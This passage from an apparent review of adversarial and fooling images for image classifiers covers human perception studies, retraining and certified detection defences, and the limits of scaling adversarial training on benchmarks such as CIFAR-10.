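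The harder test is also biased, because researchers who search 999 other classes for the best fits for a pattern will probably find some that people like as much as the network's label. Random labels test whether a pattern contains any evidence for the class, while similar labels test whether that evidence is enough to single the class out. The second view requires only that patterns contain some evidence, so the experiment does not refute it.

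How often people agree with the classifier also depends on which images they see. Nguyen and colleagues had published five evolved images for each class, and Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the class. Other participants then labelled the chosen images, picking from the network's label and three random ones. They picked the network's label much more often than chance for the images judged most like the class, and less often than chance for those judged least like it, although the network was equally confident in both.

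Participants were at chance on static evolved to fool a digit classifier. They were also at chance on static that Dujmović and colleagues made by following the gradient from random noise, and did no better than chance on any individual image of that kind. Zhou and Firestone had noticed a small object-like shape, often near the centre, in the evolved static they used, which may be why people could match some of it to labels.

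Zhou and Firestone had anticipated several objections. They doubted that people would recognise most of the images without a list of labels, but pointed out that a classifier also has to pick from a list. People can say that a cloud looks like a dog without believing it is one, but a classifier's label doesn't distinguish looking like a dog from being one. That difference explains why nobody mistakes the golden blob for a real bagel, but not why people are barely better than chance at choosing "volcano" over "table lamp", since that task only requires them to pick the better match.

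Zhou and Firestone also argued that people may miss faint perturbations because of the limits of their eyes, not because they recognise objects differently. Dujmović and colleagues replied that eyesight is unlikely to be the main reason, because one algorithm produced both images that people could match to the classifier's label and images that they could not. Zhou and Firestone conjectured that if an adversarial pattern is visible and fools many good classifiers, people will tend to judge that it resembles the target class. Dujmović and colleagues came close to testing this with 20 evolved images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. People agreed with the networks well above chance when the alternative labels were random, but slightly below chance when the alternatives were similar.

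### Small perturbations in a brief glimpse

People can reason about visible patterns, but a small perturbation looks like faint noise, so any effect on people would be more surprising. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) looked for such an effect in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They showed 38 people each photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns that cut short further processing. Participants then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

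The researchers made the perturbations with ten networks at once, after adding a layer that blurs the edges of an image as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 out of 255, four times the usual cap of 8. For comparison, they flipped the same perturbation upside down before adding it to the image. The flipped version had the same amount of noise but changed the answers of test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images.

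| Pair of classes | People less accurate than on unaltered photographs | People less accurate than with the upside-down perturbation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cat or dog | 29 of 35 | 22 of 35 |
| Spider or snake | 19 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 21 of 32 | 23 of 32 |

Accuracy could drop simply because the perturbation hides part of the animal. Elsayed and colleagues therefore also showed people photographs in which neither answer was right, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog" in a session about cats and dogs, with the perturbation capped at 40. In all three groups, people chose the target class more than half of the time, so the perturbation pushed them towards a particular answer.

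Dujmović and colleagues note that people's accuracy fell by less than ten percentage points, whereas networks misclassify such images with high confidence. People generally saw the original object when they had unlimited time.

### A slight bias without a time limit

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), a team that included many of the same researchers, later removed the time limit and made the perturbations much fainter. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, they showed people two versions of one photograph side by side. Pixel values could change by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16. In one experiment, the photograph showed an object such as an omelette, but one version was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants had to say which was more cat-like.

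About 390 people took part in each of three such experiments. On average, they chose the picture the networks favoured more often than chance, by 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two. The bias grew with the size of the perturbation but was detectable even at a limit of 2. When the researchers asked about the other target class, people's choices between the same two pictures shifted accordingly, so they were not just picking the clearer or the more distorted picture.

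This is very different from seeing a cat. In the omelette type of experiment, with a limit of 2, people chose the expected picture 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. If people had clearly seen the cat in some pairs and guessed in the rest, seeing it in only 4% of pairs would have been enough to reach 52%. The equivalent figure for the network is about 71%. More likely, people had a very weak signal in many pairs. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) write in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, a summary for Google DeepMind, that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily and that people still clearly see the original object.

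Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the shared bias to statistical patterns in natural images that both people and networks pick up. Perturbations from convolutional networks and from transformers both biased people, which suggests that the bias doesn't depend on a network having a brain-like design. When people compared images perturbed using each kind of network, they more often chose the transformer's as closer to the target class. The transformer's perturbations also followed the edges in the photograph more closely.

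### Images that a network treats as equal to a photograph

Another approach tests whether networks and people ignore the same details. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) began with random noise and adjusted it until the activity in one chosen layer of a network nearly matched the activity for a real photograph. The activity in every later layer then matches too, so the network gives the new image, called a model metamer, the same label as the photograph. If the network ignores only details that people also ignore, such as a change in lighting, people should recognise the object in the metamer.

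About 20 people in each experiment sorted the images into 16 categories. They recognised metamers from early layers, which looked much like the photographs. Recognition fell steadily for those from deeper layers and was close to chance for the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. This is stronger evidence than a fooling image that people and classifiers see differently, because a late-layer metamer reproduces nearly all the activity in that layer, not just a high score for one class.

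Networks trained without labels had the same problem, as did networks trained on repainted images so that they would rely less on texture. Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, though still harder than photographs. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, the metamers of the more robust ones were not significantly easier to recognise.

Other networks also failed to recognise most late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50. Across networks and layers, people tended to recognise the metamers that other networks recognised. Much of what makes these images meaningless to people is therefore specific to the network that produced them.

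In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction, starting from a photograph and changing it until people noticed. They altered texture-like features from early and late layers of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and used each participant's answers to set the size of the next change. People were less sensitive to changes in the early-layer features, which suggests that the network matches human vision less well in its early layers than in its later ones. The result somewhat supports Zhou and Firestone's point about eyesight, although the study tested whether people notice a change, not whether they recognise an object.

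### Pictures that split robust networks

In the largest recent test, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that contain recognisable forms and on which two adversarially trained networks disagreed. One network might label a picture "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, and ten people judged each picture.

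The four networks used to make the pictures agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. The average over the four networks had to be 50%, because a person who agreed with one network in a pair disagreed with the other. Only differences between the networks were therefore informative, and none of the four did much better than the rest. According to a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a network that sorted pictures as people do would have agreed with them about 86% of the time.

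Seventeen other robust networks provide a fairer comparison because they played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. These networks clearly use some of the same evidence as people. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often.

### Faces in objects

People also see things that aren't there. Many see a face in an electrical socket, an effect called pareidolia, even though they know it isn't a real face. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, tested six vision models on 4,536 photographs of such objects. Each model had to label the face-like area as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other.

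The main comparison used 400 areas that people had described as non-human faces. The researchers also tested three substitutes for each area: a piece of the background, the same area cut into 64 tiles and shuffled, and a plain patch of its average colour. The table shows how often each model answered "human" when the options described kinds of face, such as "a human face".

| Model | Face-like area | Background | Shuffled | Plain colour |
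|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0% | 12.2% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2% | 51.5% | 59.0% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| CLIP, smaller version | 18.8% | 28.2% | 86.0% | 31.0% |
| CLIP, larger version | 43.8% | 50.5% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 5.0% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 0.5% |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL labelled the face-like areas "human" about equally often, but for different reasons. LLaVA-1.5 relied on the arrangement of the face, since its rate fell sharply when the arrangement was removed. Qwen2-VL gave the same label to every blank patch, and even when there was no image, so its answer came from the wording of the question. Without the descriptions, it labelled none of the blank patches "human". A specialised face detector found a face in only about 1% of the face-like areas.

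CLIP's errors resemble those of a classifier with no option for "none of these". Its "other" category initially had the caption "none of the above", which describes nothing an image could match. When Chen and colleagues used several captions per category, including "a texture or pattern that is not a face", the smaller CLIP's rate for shuffled areas fell from 86.0% to 22.0%. None of the six models is among the best of late 2026, and none of the pictures was adversarial. But the experiment shows why a correct guess about a strange image can mislead unless researchers also test the image with its structure removed.

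### Consequences for the three views

The human experiments support the second view most, but only for some images. People guess the labels of evolved patterns too often for those labels to be arbitrary, and small perturbations bias people's answers, which suggests that the perturbations also contain something associated with the target class. However, Elsayed and colleagues, like Veerabadran and colleagues, made their perturbations with several networks at once, which favours patterns that many networks share. In an informal check by Elsayed and colleagues, a cat altered to look like a dog looked less dog-like as they used fewer networks, so a perturbation made for one network might not affect people at all.

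Non-robust features could be real and still invisible to people, so static that nobody can decipher does not refute the second view. Metamers are harder to reconcile with that view. If they contained evidence generally present in photographs, other networks trained on the same photographs should recognise them more often than they do. Interference inside a particular network would better explain why other networks often fail to recognise them.

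The first view can account for a model's confident answers when it labels static that people can't decipher or detects people in blank patches, since these inputs are unlike its training data. It doesn't explain why people can guess some of the labels.

The third view predicts that most images in a class region mean nothing to people. The closest human test of this used static that Dujmović and colleagues generated with gradients, much as Salvatore and colleagues sampled class regions. People scored no better than chance on it. The search that produced the evolved patterns can draw only regular shapes, so people's modest success with them is weak evidence about the rest of the region. Salvatore and colleagues recognised animals in samples from robust networks, but did not test whether participants would recognise them too.

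## Can a classifier learn to reject abstract patterns?

If the first view is right, training a classifier to reject abstract patterns should protect it. To test this, researchers retrain the classifier on known patterns and then search for new ones that fool it.

### A class for fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues evolved CPPN patterns, the regular kind drawn by small networks, to fool a classifier. They added these patterns to the training data as an extra class for fooling images, trained a second classifier on the enlarged set, and evolved new patterns to fool it.

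On MNIST, the new class began with 6,000 patterns, about as many images as each digit has, and grew by 1,000 in each later round. By the fifteenth network, it made up about a quarter of the training images. The newly evolved patterns still reached a median confidence of 99.15%. The median had dropped sharply only twice, to 72.5% for the fourth network and 76.1% for the seventh, and each time it rose back above 97% for the next network.

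On ImageNet, one round of retraining reduced the median confidence for new CPPN patterns from 88.1% to 11.7%, while the error rate on ordinary test photographs stayed at 42.6%. The researchers had added 9,000 patterns, about seven times the number of images in an ordinary class. Retraining without this imbalance did not stop patterns from fooling the classifier.

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that CPPN patterns are easier to distinguish from photographs than from handwritten digits. To find out what the retrained network had learned, they showed it 70 recognisable CPPN images that people had bred on the website Picbreeder. It put 45 of them in the fooling class, so it had partly learned what CPPN images look like, whether or not they show an object. This makes the fall to 11.7% weaker evidence than it seems, because an attacker could switch to static or to a few coloured dots, which look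 nothing like CPPN images.

Another simple safeguard is to accept a label only if several networks agree on it. The 2014 search against three networks at once suggests this is not enough. For nearly a quarter of the ImageNet classes, it reached an average confidence of at least 90% across the three networks. No network can give more than 100%, so each must have given the label at least 70%.

### The 2025 repeat

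Gupta and colleagues repeated the retraining on three ImageNet classifiers, using 10,000 fooling images for training and 2,000 for validation. They then attacked the retrained classifiers with CPPN patterns, directly encoded static, and SPOOF, which changes a black image one pixel value at a time. The table shows median confidence before and after retraining.

| Classifier | CPPN patterns | Directly encoded static | SPOOF |
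|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AlexNet | 90.81% → 83.97% | 99.91% → 99.72% | 96.85% → 97.24% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62% → 60.05% | 79.51% → 2.60% | 98.02% → 99.72% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48% → 75.42% | 99.49% → 99.95% | 99.61% → 99.99% |

Retraining clearly worked in only one of the nine cases, static against ResNet-50. In that case, the search still produced the chosen label for 35.4% of classes, mostly with low confidence.

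The SPOOF figures from before and after retraining are not directly comparable, because SPOOF had 50,000 queries per class before retraining and 150,000 afterwards. It got the extra queries because confidence was still rising when the first 50,000 ran out. Retraining therefore slowed the search, but tripling the number of queries overcame the delay.

A more important limitation is that Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each classifier. This layer adds up weighted features from the earlier layers, so retraining it could change the weights but not the features themselves. If those features are nearly the same for a black image with coloured dots and a photograph of a bubble, no set of weights will reliably separate the two.

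The results for AlexNet suggest that it matters how much of the network is retrained. Both studies attacked it with CPPN patterns after adding a similar number of fooling images to the training data. The median confidence fell to 11.7% in the 2014 study, which trained the whole network, but only to 83.97% in the 2025 study, which retrained just the last layer. The 2025 results show that a quick repair to the last layer does not work, but they provide little evidence about retraining every layer.

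### Training for low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues kept the original classes and trained the network to spread its confidence evenly among them when it receives noise. Training minimises

average of −ln(confidence in the correct class) + λ × average of ln(highest confidence)

where the first average is over ordinary training images and the second is over noise images. The first term is the usual loss. The second is smallest when all classes have equal confidence. With ten classes, its lowest value is ln(0.1), or −2.30, while a noise image with 99% confidence in one class contributes −0.01. The researchers set λ to 1, so half of the images in each training batch were noise. They made the noise from random pixel values or by shuffling the pixels of training images, then blurred it and stretched its contrast.

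They also developed a stricter version, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET). Before each training step, ACET searches around every noise image for the version that the network classifies with the highest confidence, then trains the network to give that version low confidence. The search takes 40 steps of projected gradient descent and can change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 out of 255. The test attack had the same limit but took 200 steps.

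The table shows the average top confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10. The lowest possible value is 10%.

| Images | Ordinary training | Training on noise | ACET |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered by an attacker | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
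| Test photographs altered by an attacker | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |

Training on noise lowered the network's confidence on noise, but an attacker could still find a nearby image that the network labelled with almost complete confidence. ACET largely prevented this without reducing accuracy on ordinary photographs, where the error rate was 8.44%, compared with 8.87% after ordinary training.

ACET made the network much less confident about unfamiliar images of house numbers but not of classrooms, which look more like its training photographs. The effect of ACET also varied with the training dataset when Hein and colleagues repeated their scaled-up noise test on the new networks. After ACET, the CIFAR-10 network was more than 95% confident about only 3.4% of these images, down from 99.9%. A network trained on house numbers was still that confident about 50.2% of them, although its average confidence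 on attacked noise of the kind used in training was only 10.1%.

### An extra class that wins far from the data

Adding an ordinary extra class does not stop a ReLU network from becoming overconfident far from its training data, because the score of one of the original classes may still grow fastest as inputs move away from that data. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) solved this in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* by giving the extra class a score that grows faster than any other. This score is a weighted sum of the squares of the features in the last hidden layer, with only positive weights, whereas an ordinary class score is a weighted sum of the features themselves.

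Suppose there is a single feature g, an ordinary class scores 2g, and the extra class scores 0.1g² − 5. The ordinary class is ahead 20 to 5 at g = 10, but the extra class is ahead 995 to 200 at g = 100. Rashid and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network the extra class eventually has the highest score in almost every direction.

One test of the method used random noise multiplied by 10,000 and a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images. A standard CIFAR-10 network accepted all of the noise, while a network using the method accepted none. A network with an ordinary extra class accepted 20% on average, but this varied greatly between training runs.

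The guarantee does not help against fooling images, because it covers inputs such as noise multiplied by 10,000, which is far outside the range of valid pixel values. The new method wrongly accepted 6.0% of valid images from unfamiliar datasets, about the same as the 5.7% for an ordinary extra class.

### Detectors with proofs

An out-of-distribution detector decides whether an image is unlike the training data. The simplest one rejects an image when the classifier's highest confidence is below a threshold. Researchers often score detectors by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar image has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Perfect separation gives 100% and guessing gives 50%. If an attacker can raise the confidence of the unfamiliar images, the AUC can fall to zero.

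Tests that attack such detectors can overstate how robust they are. Training for low confidence can make the confidence completely flat around an unfamiliar image, so the gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) therefore started their attacks from several places, including a lower-contrast copy of the image, and added an attack that does not use gradients. They found ACET much weaker than earlier tests had suggested. In their version, which was trained on unrelated photographs instead of noise, the AUC for house numbers fell from 99.3% to 4.6% under attack, although each pixel value could change by only 0.01, or 2.55 out of 255. This is a reason to distrust the 2018 results on noise, though it does not directly overturn them.

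A proof avoids the problem because it covers every possible attack within the limit. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) uses interval bound propagation, which replaces the value of each pixel and neuron with a range. Suppose a neuron multiplies two pixel values, 0.50 and 0.20, by weights of 3 and −2 and adds the results. Its output is 1.10. If each pixel can change by 0.01, the highest possible output is 3 × 0.51 − 2 × 0.19 = 1.15, and the lowest is 3 × 0.49 − 2 × 0.21 = 1.05. The method uses this range to calculate the ranges in the next layer, and so on up to the class scores.

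The final ranges limit the gaps between scores, which in turn limits the confidence. If no class's score in a ten-class network can exceed another's by more than 1, the highest possible confidence is e / (e + 9), or 23%. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained networks to keep this limit low for unfamiliar photographs. For a picture of a chimpanzee, which is not a CIFAR-10 class, they proved that changing each pixel value by up to 0.01 could not raise the confidence for any class above 22.7%.

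The guarantees extended to images unlike those used in training. The strictest CIFAR-10 version had a guaranteed AUC of 99.0% for random noise. A network trained on MNIST digits had an average confidence of 98.4% on digits. Its average confidence on handwritten letters was 27.1%, compared with 91.5% after ordinary training.

This strict version was worse at telling CIFAR-10 photographs from similar photographs of other objects, with an AUC of 70.0% on unaltered images, compared with 84.3% after ordinary training. Some of the supposedly unfamiliar training photographs showed objects from CIFAR-10 classes, so training the classifier to be less confident on them also made it less confident on familiar images. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore made a second version, GOOD80, which applies the worst-case limit only to the easiest 80% of the unfamiliar photographs.

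Both versions also require a fairly shallow network, because the ranges become too wide to be useful in a deep one. They are calculated as if every number took its worst value at once, which is usually impossible. Bitterwolf and colleagues reported almost no loss of accuracy compared with an ordinary network of the same design, but that design was less accurate than a good ResNet.

Meinke and colleagues avoided this cost with a system called ProoD, which uses two networks. A deep one classifies the image, and a small one, trained with interval bounds, estimates the probability q that the image is familiar. The confidence in a class is

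q × (the deep network's confidence) + (1 − q) / K

where K is the number of classes. If the proof shows that q cannot exceed 0.2 near some unfamiliar image, then with ten classes the confidence cannot exceed 0.2 + 0.8 / 10 = 28%, even if an attacker makes the deep network completely certain.

The table compares CIFAR-10 classifiers on blurred noise, the closest of their tests to abstract patterns. Outlier exposure trains a classifier to have low confidence on unrelated photographs, without searching for worst-case inputs.

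| Method | Accuracy | AUC, unaltered noise | AUC, attacked noise | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 95.01% | 98.0% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.91% | 99.9% | 1.5% | 0% |
| ACET | 93.43% | 99.9% | 40.2% | 0% |
| GOOD80 | 87.39% | 96.2% | 89.9% | 72.9% |
| ProoD | 94.99% | 99.9% | 38.8% | 38.2% |

GOOD80 was the most reliable on noise but about 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary training. ProoD kept its accuracy, but after an attack its confidence was higher on noise than on real photographs more than half the time. The small gap between its last two figures shows that this weakness is real and not just the result of a loose proof. ProoD did better on higher-resolution photographs of animals, with a guaranteed AUC of 52.7% for noise and 67.4% for aeroplanes.

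A working detector also needs a threshold. Meinke and colleagues found that no existing method, including theirs, could give a useful guarantee about how many attacked images would pass a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

The proofs also cover only small changes to particular images, while someone making a fooling image can start anywhere and change the pixels as much as they like. With a limit of 0.01 in either direction, each proof covers one-fiftieth of the range of each pixel value, so covering every possible CIFAR-10 image would take at least 50^3,072 proofs. A proof can show that no small change to a given patch of static will fool the detector, but it can't rule out that a search will find other static that does.

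### Why modelling the density of images disappointed

In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues suggested distrusting the label of any improbable image, but they could not test this remedy. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested several kinds of model that estimate the probability density of images and found that the basic idea fails.

One of these models, Glow, was trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. The researchers measured its density in bits per pixel value, where a lower number means a more probable image. The training photographs averaged 3.386 bits and CIFAR-10 test photographs averaged 3.464, but photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, averaged only 2.389. Over 3,072 pixel values, the 1.075-bit difference means that Glow gave a typical house number about 10^994 times the density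 of a typical test photograph. A model trained on clothing images similarly gave handwritten digits a higher density than clothing, and two other types of model made the same mistakes.

An image can have a high density without being typical. For example, a model might describe an image by 3,072 independent numbers, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest where every number is 0, at about 10^667 times that of a typical sample. Yet the model would almost never generate anything close to that point, because 3,072 random numbers are practically never all near zero. Images that vary less than the training data can get a high density in the same way. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem is worst for images that are "simpler" than the training set.

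A density model might fail to detect simple fooling images. It should give random static a low density because static is complicated, but it might rate SPOOF's mostly black images as more probable than photographs because they are very simple.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed rejecting images whose density is too far below or above the usual value for the training data. This caught the unfamiliar images in several cases where the simpler rule had failed. It may not stop an attacker, who could add just enough detail to a simple fooling image to bring its density into the normal range.

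### Recent work on detection under attack

Newer research on detection mostly deals with altered photographs. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a detector on photographs perturbed by projected gradient descent, and the detector also performed well on four other attacks without retraining. A fooling-image class needs this kind of generalisation, but the paper did not test the detector on fooling images.

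*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that earlier detectors treat perturbed photographs of familiar objects as unfamiliar. It uses adversarial training to make detection more reliable under attack. A detector for everyday use has to tell these photographs apart from images of unfamiliar things, because an attacker could disable a system that rejected every slightly altered photograph.

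### Which view the results favour

Training can make a classifier less confident on unfamiliar images, often with little loss of accuracy, as the first view holds. But most of the results go against that view's other prediction, that a classifier that recognises unfamiliar images will resist new patterns designed to fool it. The clearest case is the CIFAR-10 network that had learned to be as unsure as possible about noise images. An attacker could still raise its confidence to 98.5% by altering those images.

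The third view explains this better. If each class region contains an enormous variety of static, training on thousands of examples removes only a tiny part of it, and a new search finds another part. ACET provides limited further support. It used no altered photographs in training but reduced the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on them from 100% to 63.3%, as one would expect if the same oversized regions cause both problems. However, lower confidence does not mean a correct label, and stronger attacks might have raised the confidence again.

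The results are less informative about the second view. The ImageNet network that learned to reject CPPN patterns remained just as accurate on photographs, so a pattern can contain real evidence for a class and still be easy to reject if its style distinguishes it from photographs.

A more decisive experiment would train every layer of a modern classifier to reject fooling images, running new searches throughout training. It would then attack the classifier with a type of search not used in training. If the classifier still recognised photographs well and even a very long search could not raise its confidence on abstract patterns, the first view would be largely right, and the class regions would be easier to shrink than the third view suggests. If each new type of search succeeded, as new CPPN searches did on MNIST, the third view would have much stronger support.

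## Does training on adversarial images close the gap with human vision?

Retraining classifiers on fooling images has mostly failed to stop new ones from fooling them. Training them on slightly altered photographs, known as adversarial training, has worked better, and between 2017 and 2024 it raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44% to almost 74%. This narrowed but did not close the gap with human vision, and networks trained this way still confidently label static as objects.

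### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training photographs. Mądry and colleagues instead lowered the loss on the worst version of each photograph that an attacker could make within a limit. Training then looks for the weights that minimise

average over training images of (highest J(x + δ, y) for any allowed δ)

where δ is the perturbation and J is the loss. The part in brackets is the attacker's problem, and the defender solves the rest by adjusting the weights.

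Nobody can find the worst perturbation exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent. With the settings that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used for CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, a basic training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 images with their correct labels.
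2. Add a random perturbation of at most 8/255 per pixel value to each image.
3. Take ten steps of projected gradient descent, each of size 2/255, to raise the loss.
4. Shift the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on the altered images.

Suppose the network is 95% confident that a photograph shows a frog, which gives a loss of 0.05. Ordinary training on this photograph would hardly change the weights. If the attack lowers that confidence to 30%, the loss rises to 1.20, and training on the altered photograph has a large effect on the weights.

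The ten attack steps make each training step require about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. A single-step attack would require less, but *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) notes that networks trained that way do not withstand projected gradient descent. Mądry and colleagues found that training against the stronger attack also protected networks against many other kinds of attack, and that larger networks benefited more.

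Bartoldson and colleagues also used a common variant called TRADES, which minimises

loss on the original image + β × difference between the outputs for the original and altered images

They set β to 5. A larger β makes the network more consistent under attack, usually at the expense of accuracy on ordinary photographs.

### Why accuracy on ordinary photographs falls

A linear classifier shows where the accuracy goes. Suppose photographs of one class are brighter at a certain pixel than the midpoint between two classes, by m on average. If the pixel has a positive weight w, it adds w × m to the evidence for that class. An attacker who can darken the pixel by ε reduces this to

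w × (m − ε)

Under an attack with ε = 8/255, or 0.031, a pixel with m = 0.2 still contributes 0.169 × w. A pixel with m = 0.02 contributes −0.011 × w, so adversarial training pushes its weight towards zero. But on unaltered photographs, a thousand such pixels with the same weight as the first would together provide a hundred times as much evidence as it does. Together they form a non-robust feature, and ignoring it makes the network less accurate on those photographs.

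Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured this loss of accuracy for 186 networks on RobustBench, the standard leaderboard for robust classifiers. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the robust ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images from CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less on those from ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, the gap was 17.5 points, or 14.0 when Bunzel counted only exact matches in design. The comparison is approximate because the figures for ordinary networks come from published work with varying training methods. It may also understate the loss, because some of the robust networks had additional training data.

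Bunzel cites a 2019 theoretical analysis, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, which argues that the trade-off is inherent rather than a result of poor training. That may be true of particular datasets and classifiers, but it is harder to believe of object recognition in general, since people are accurate on ordinary photographs and hard to fool with small perturbations.

### Gains on CIFAR-10

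RobustBench scores networks with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and lowers a score if a stronger attack appears. The table gives milestones for a limit of 8/255.

| Year | Main change | Accuracy on ordinary images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2017 | Training against projected gradient descent | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs and a larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
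| 2023 | 50 million images from a better diffusion model | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Changes to the network's design | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images and a larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |

More training data accounts for much of the improvement. In 2020, the WideResNet-70-16 network design reached 57.14% without extra photographs and 65.87% with them. In 2021, the same design reached 64.20% with a million generated images instead of the extra photographs. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) raised this to 70.69% by using more images of higher quality. The design changes in *Robust Principles* (2023) added only 0.38 points.

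Bartoldson and colleagues, whose network holds the record of 73.71%, found that earlier researchers had often trained networks that were too large on too few images. They trained a network with 79 million weights on more images and reached 71.59%, using the same amount of computing as the 2023 diffusion-model network, which had 267 million weights.

*MeanSparse* (2024) briefly appeared to do better. It modifies a trained network so that small variations in its internal features have less effect. Its reported robust accuracy was 75.28%, but a stronger attack later reduced this to 73.10%. In July 2026, Bunzel found that the newest network on the leaderboard still dated from 2024.

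There has been less progress on harder datasets. The leading network for CIFAR-100 on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 42.66%. For ImageNet, the best robust accuracy Bunzel reports is 62.12%, with 78.80% accuracy on ordinary photographs, but the limit there is only 4/255. That network also uses MeanSparse, so a stronger attack might lower its score too. The best ImageNet figure before MeanSparse was 59.56%.

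### How far more computing could go

To forecast further gains, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They fitted the results with a formula of the kind that researchers use for language models:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. Enlarging the network shrinks the first term and adding images shrinks the second, but neither reduces E. Higher-quality generated images lower E, but the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with perfect ones.

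Getting close to that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The record network took a little over 10^21, so the forecast extends far beyond the data. It also assumes the same family of networks and the same training method. The forecast is good evidence that scaling up this approach is impractical, but we can infer little from it about what a different approach could achieve.

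### Attacked images that mislead people

A ceiling of 90% might reflect a flaw in the test. A change of 8/255 per pixel value can matter in an image of only 32 by 32 pixels, and an attacker may sometimes alter a picture of a horse so much that it no longer looks like one. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network got 2,629 of 10,000 attacked images wrong. To check those images, three members of the team and OpenAI's GPT-4 each labelled all of them.

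The three people averaged about 64% on these images, and GPT-4 scored 44%. Assuming people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, so the attack had apparently changed the image to show a different object.

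Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. The gap is about 17 points on either version of the test. The estimates for people are rough, because all three people tested belonged to the research team and the assumption about the other 7,371 images favors people.

The comparison also favours people because the attacker used the network's own gradients to find its weaknesses, and nobody can compute the gradients of a person's visual system. People might do considerably worse against images optimised to fool them personally. The 90% figures may also agree partly by coincidence, since one is the limit of a training method and the other comes from people's answers to images made for a single network.

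### When a robust network's mistakes become recognisable

Bartoldson and colleagues report an earlier finding that perturbations made with a robust network fool people more easily, even when people have extra time to look. The linear example suggests why. A pixel's weight is also the gradient of the score with respect to that pixel. After ordinary training, many pixels with weak evidence have sizeable weights, so following the gradient makes faint changes to many pixels. Adversarial training keeps the weights of pixels with strong evidence, so following the gradient changes visible parts of the picture.

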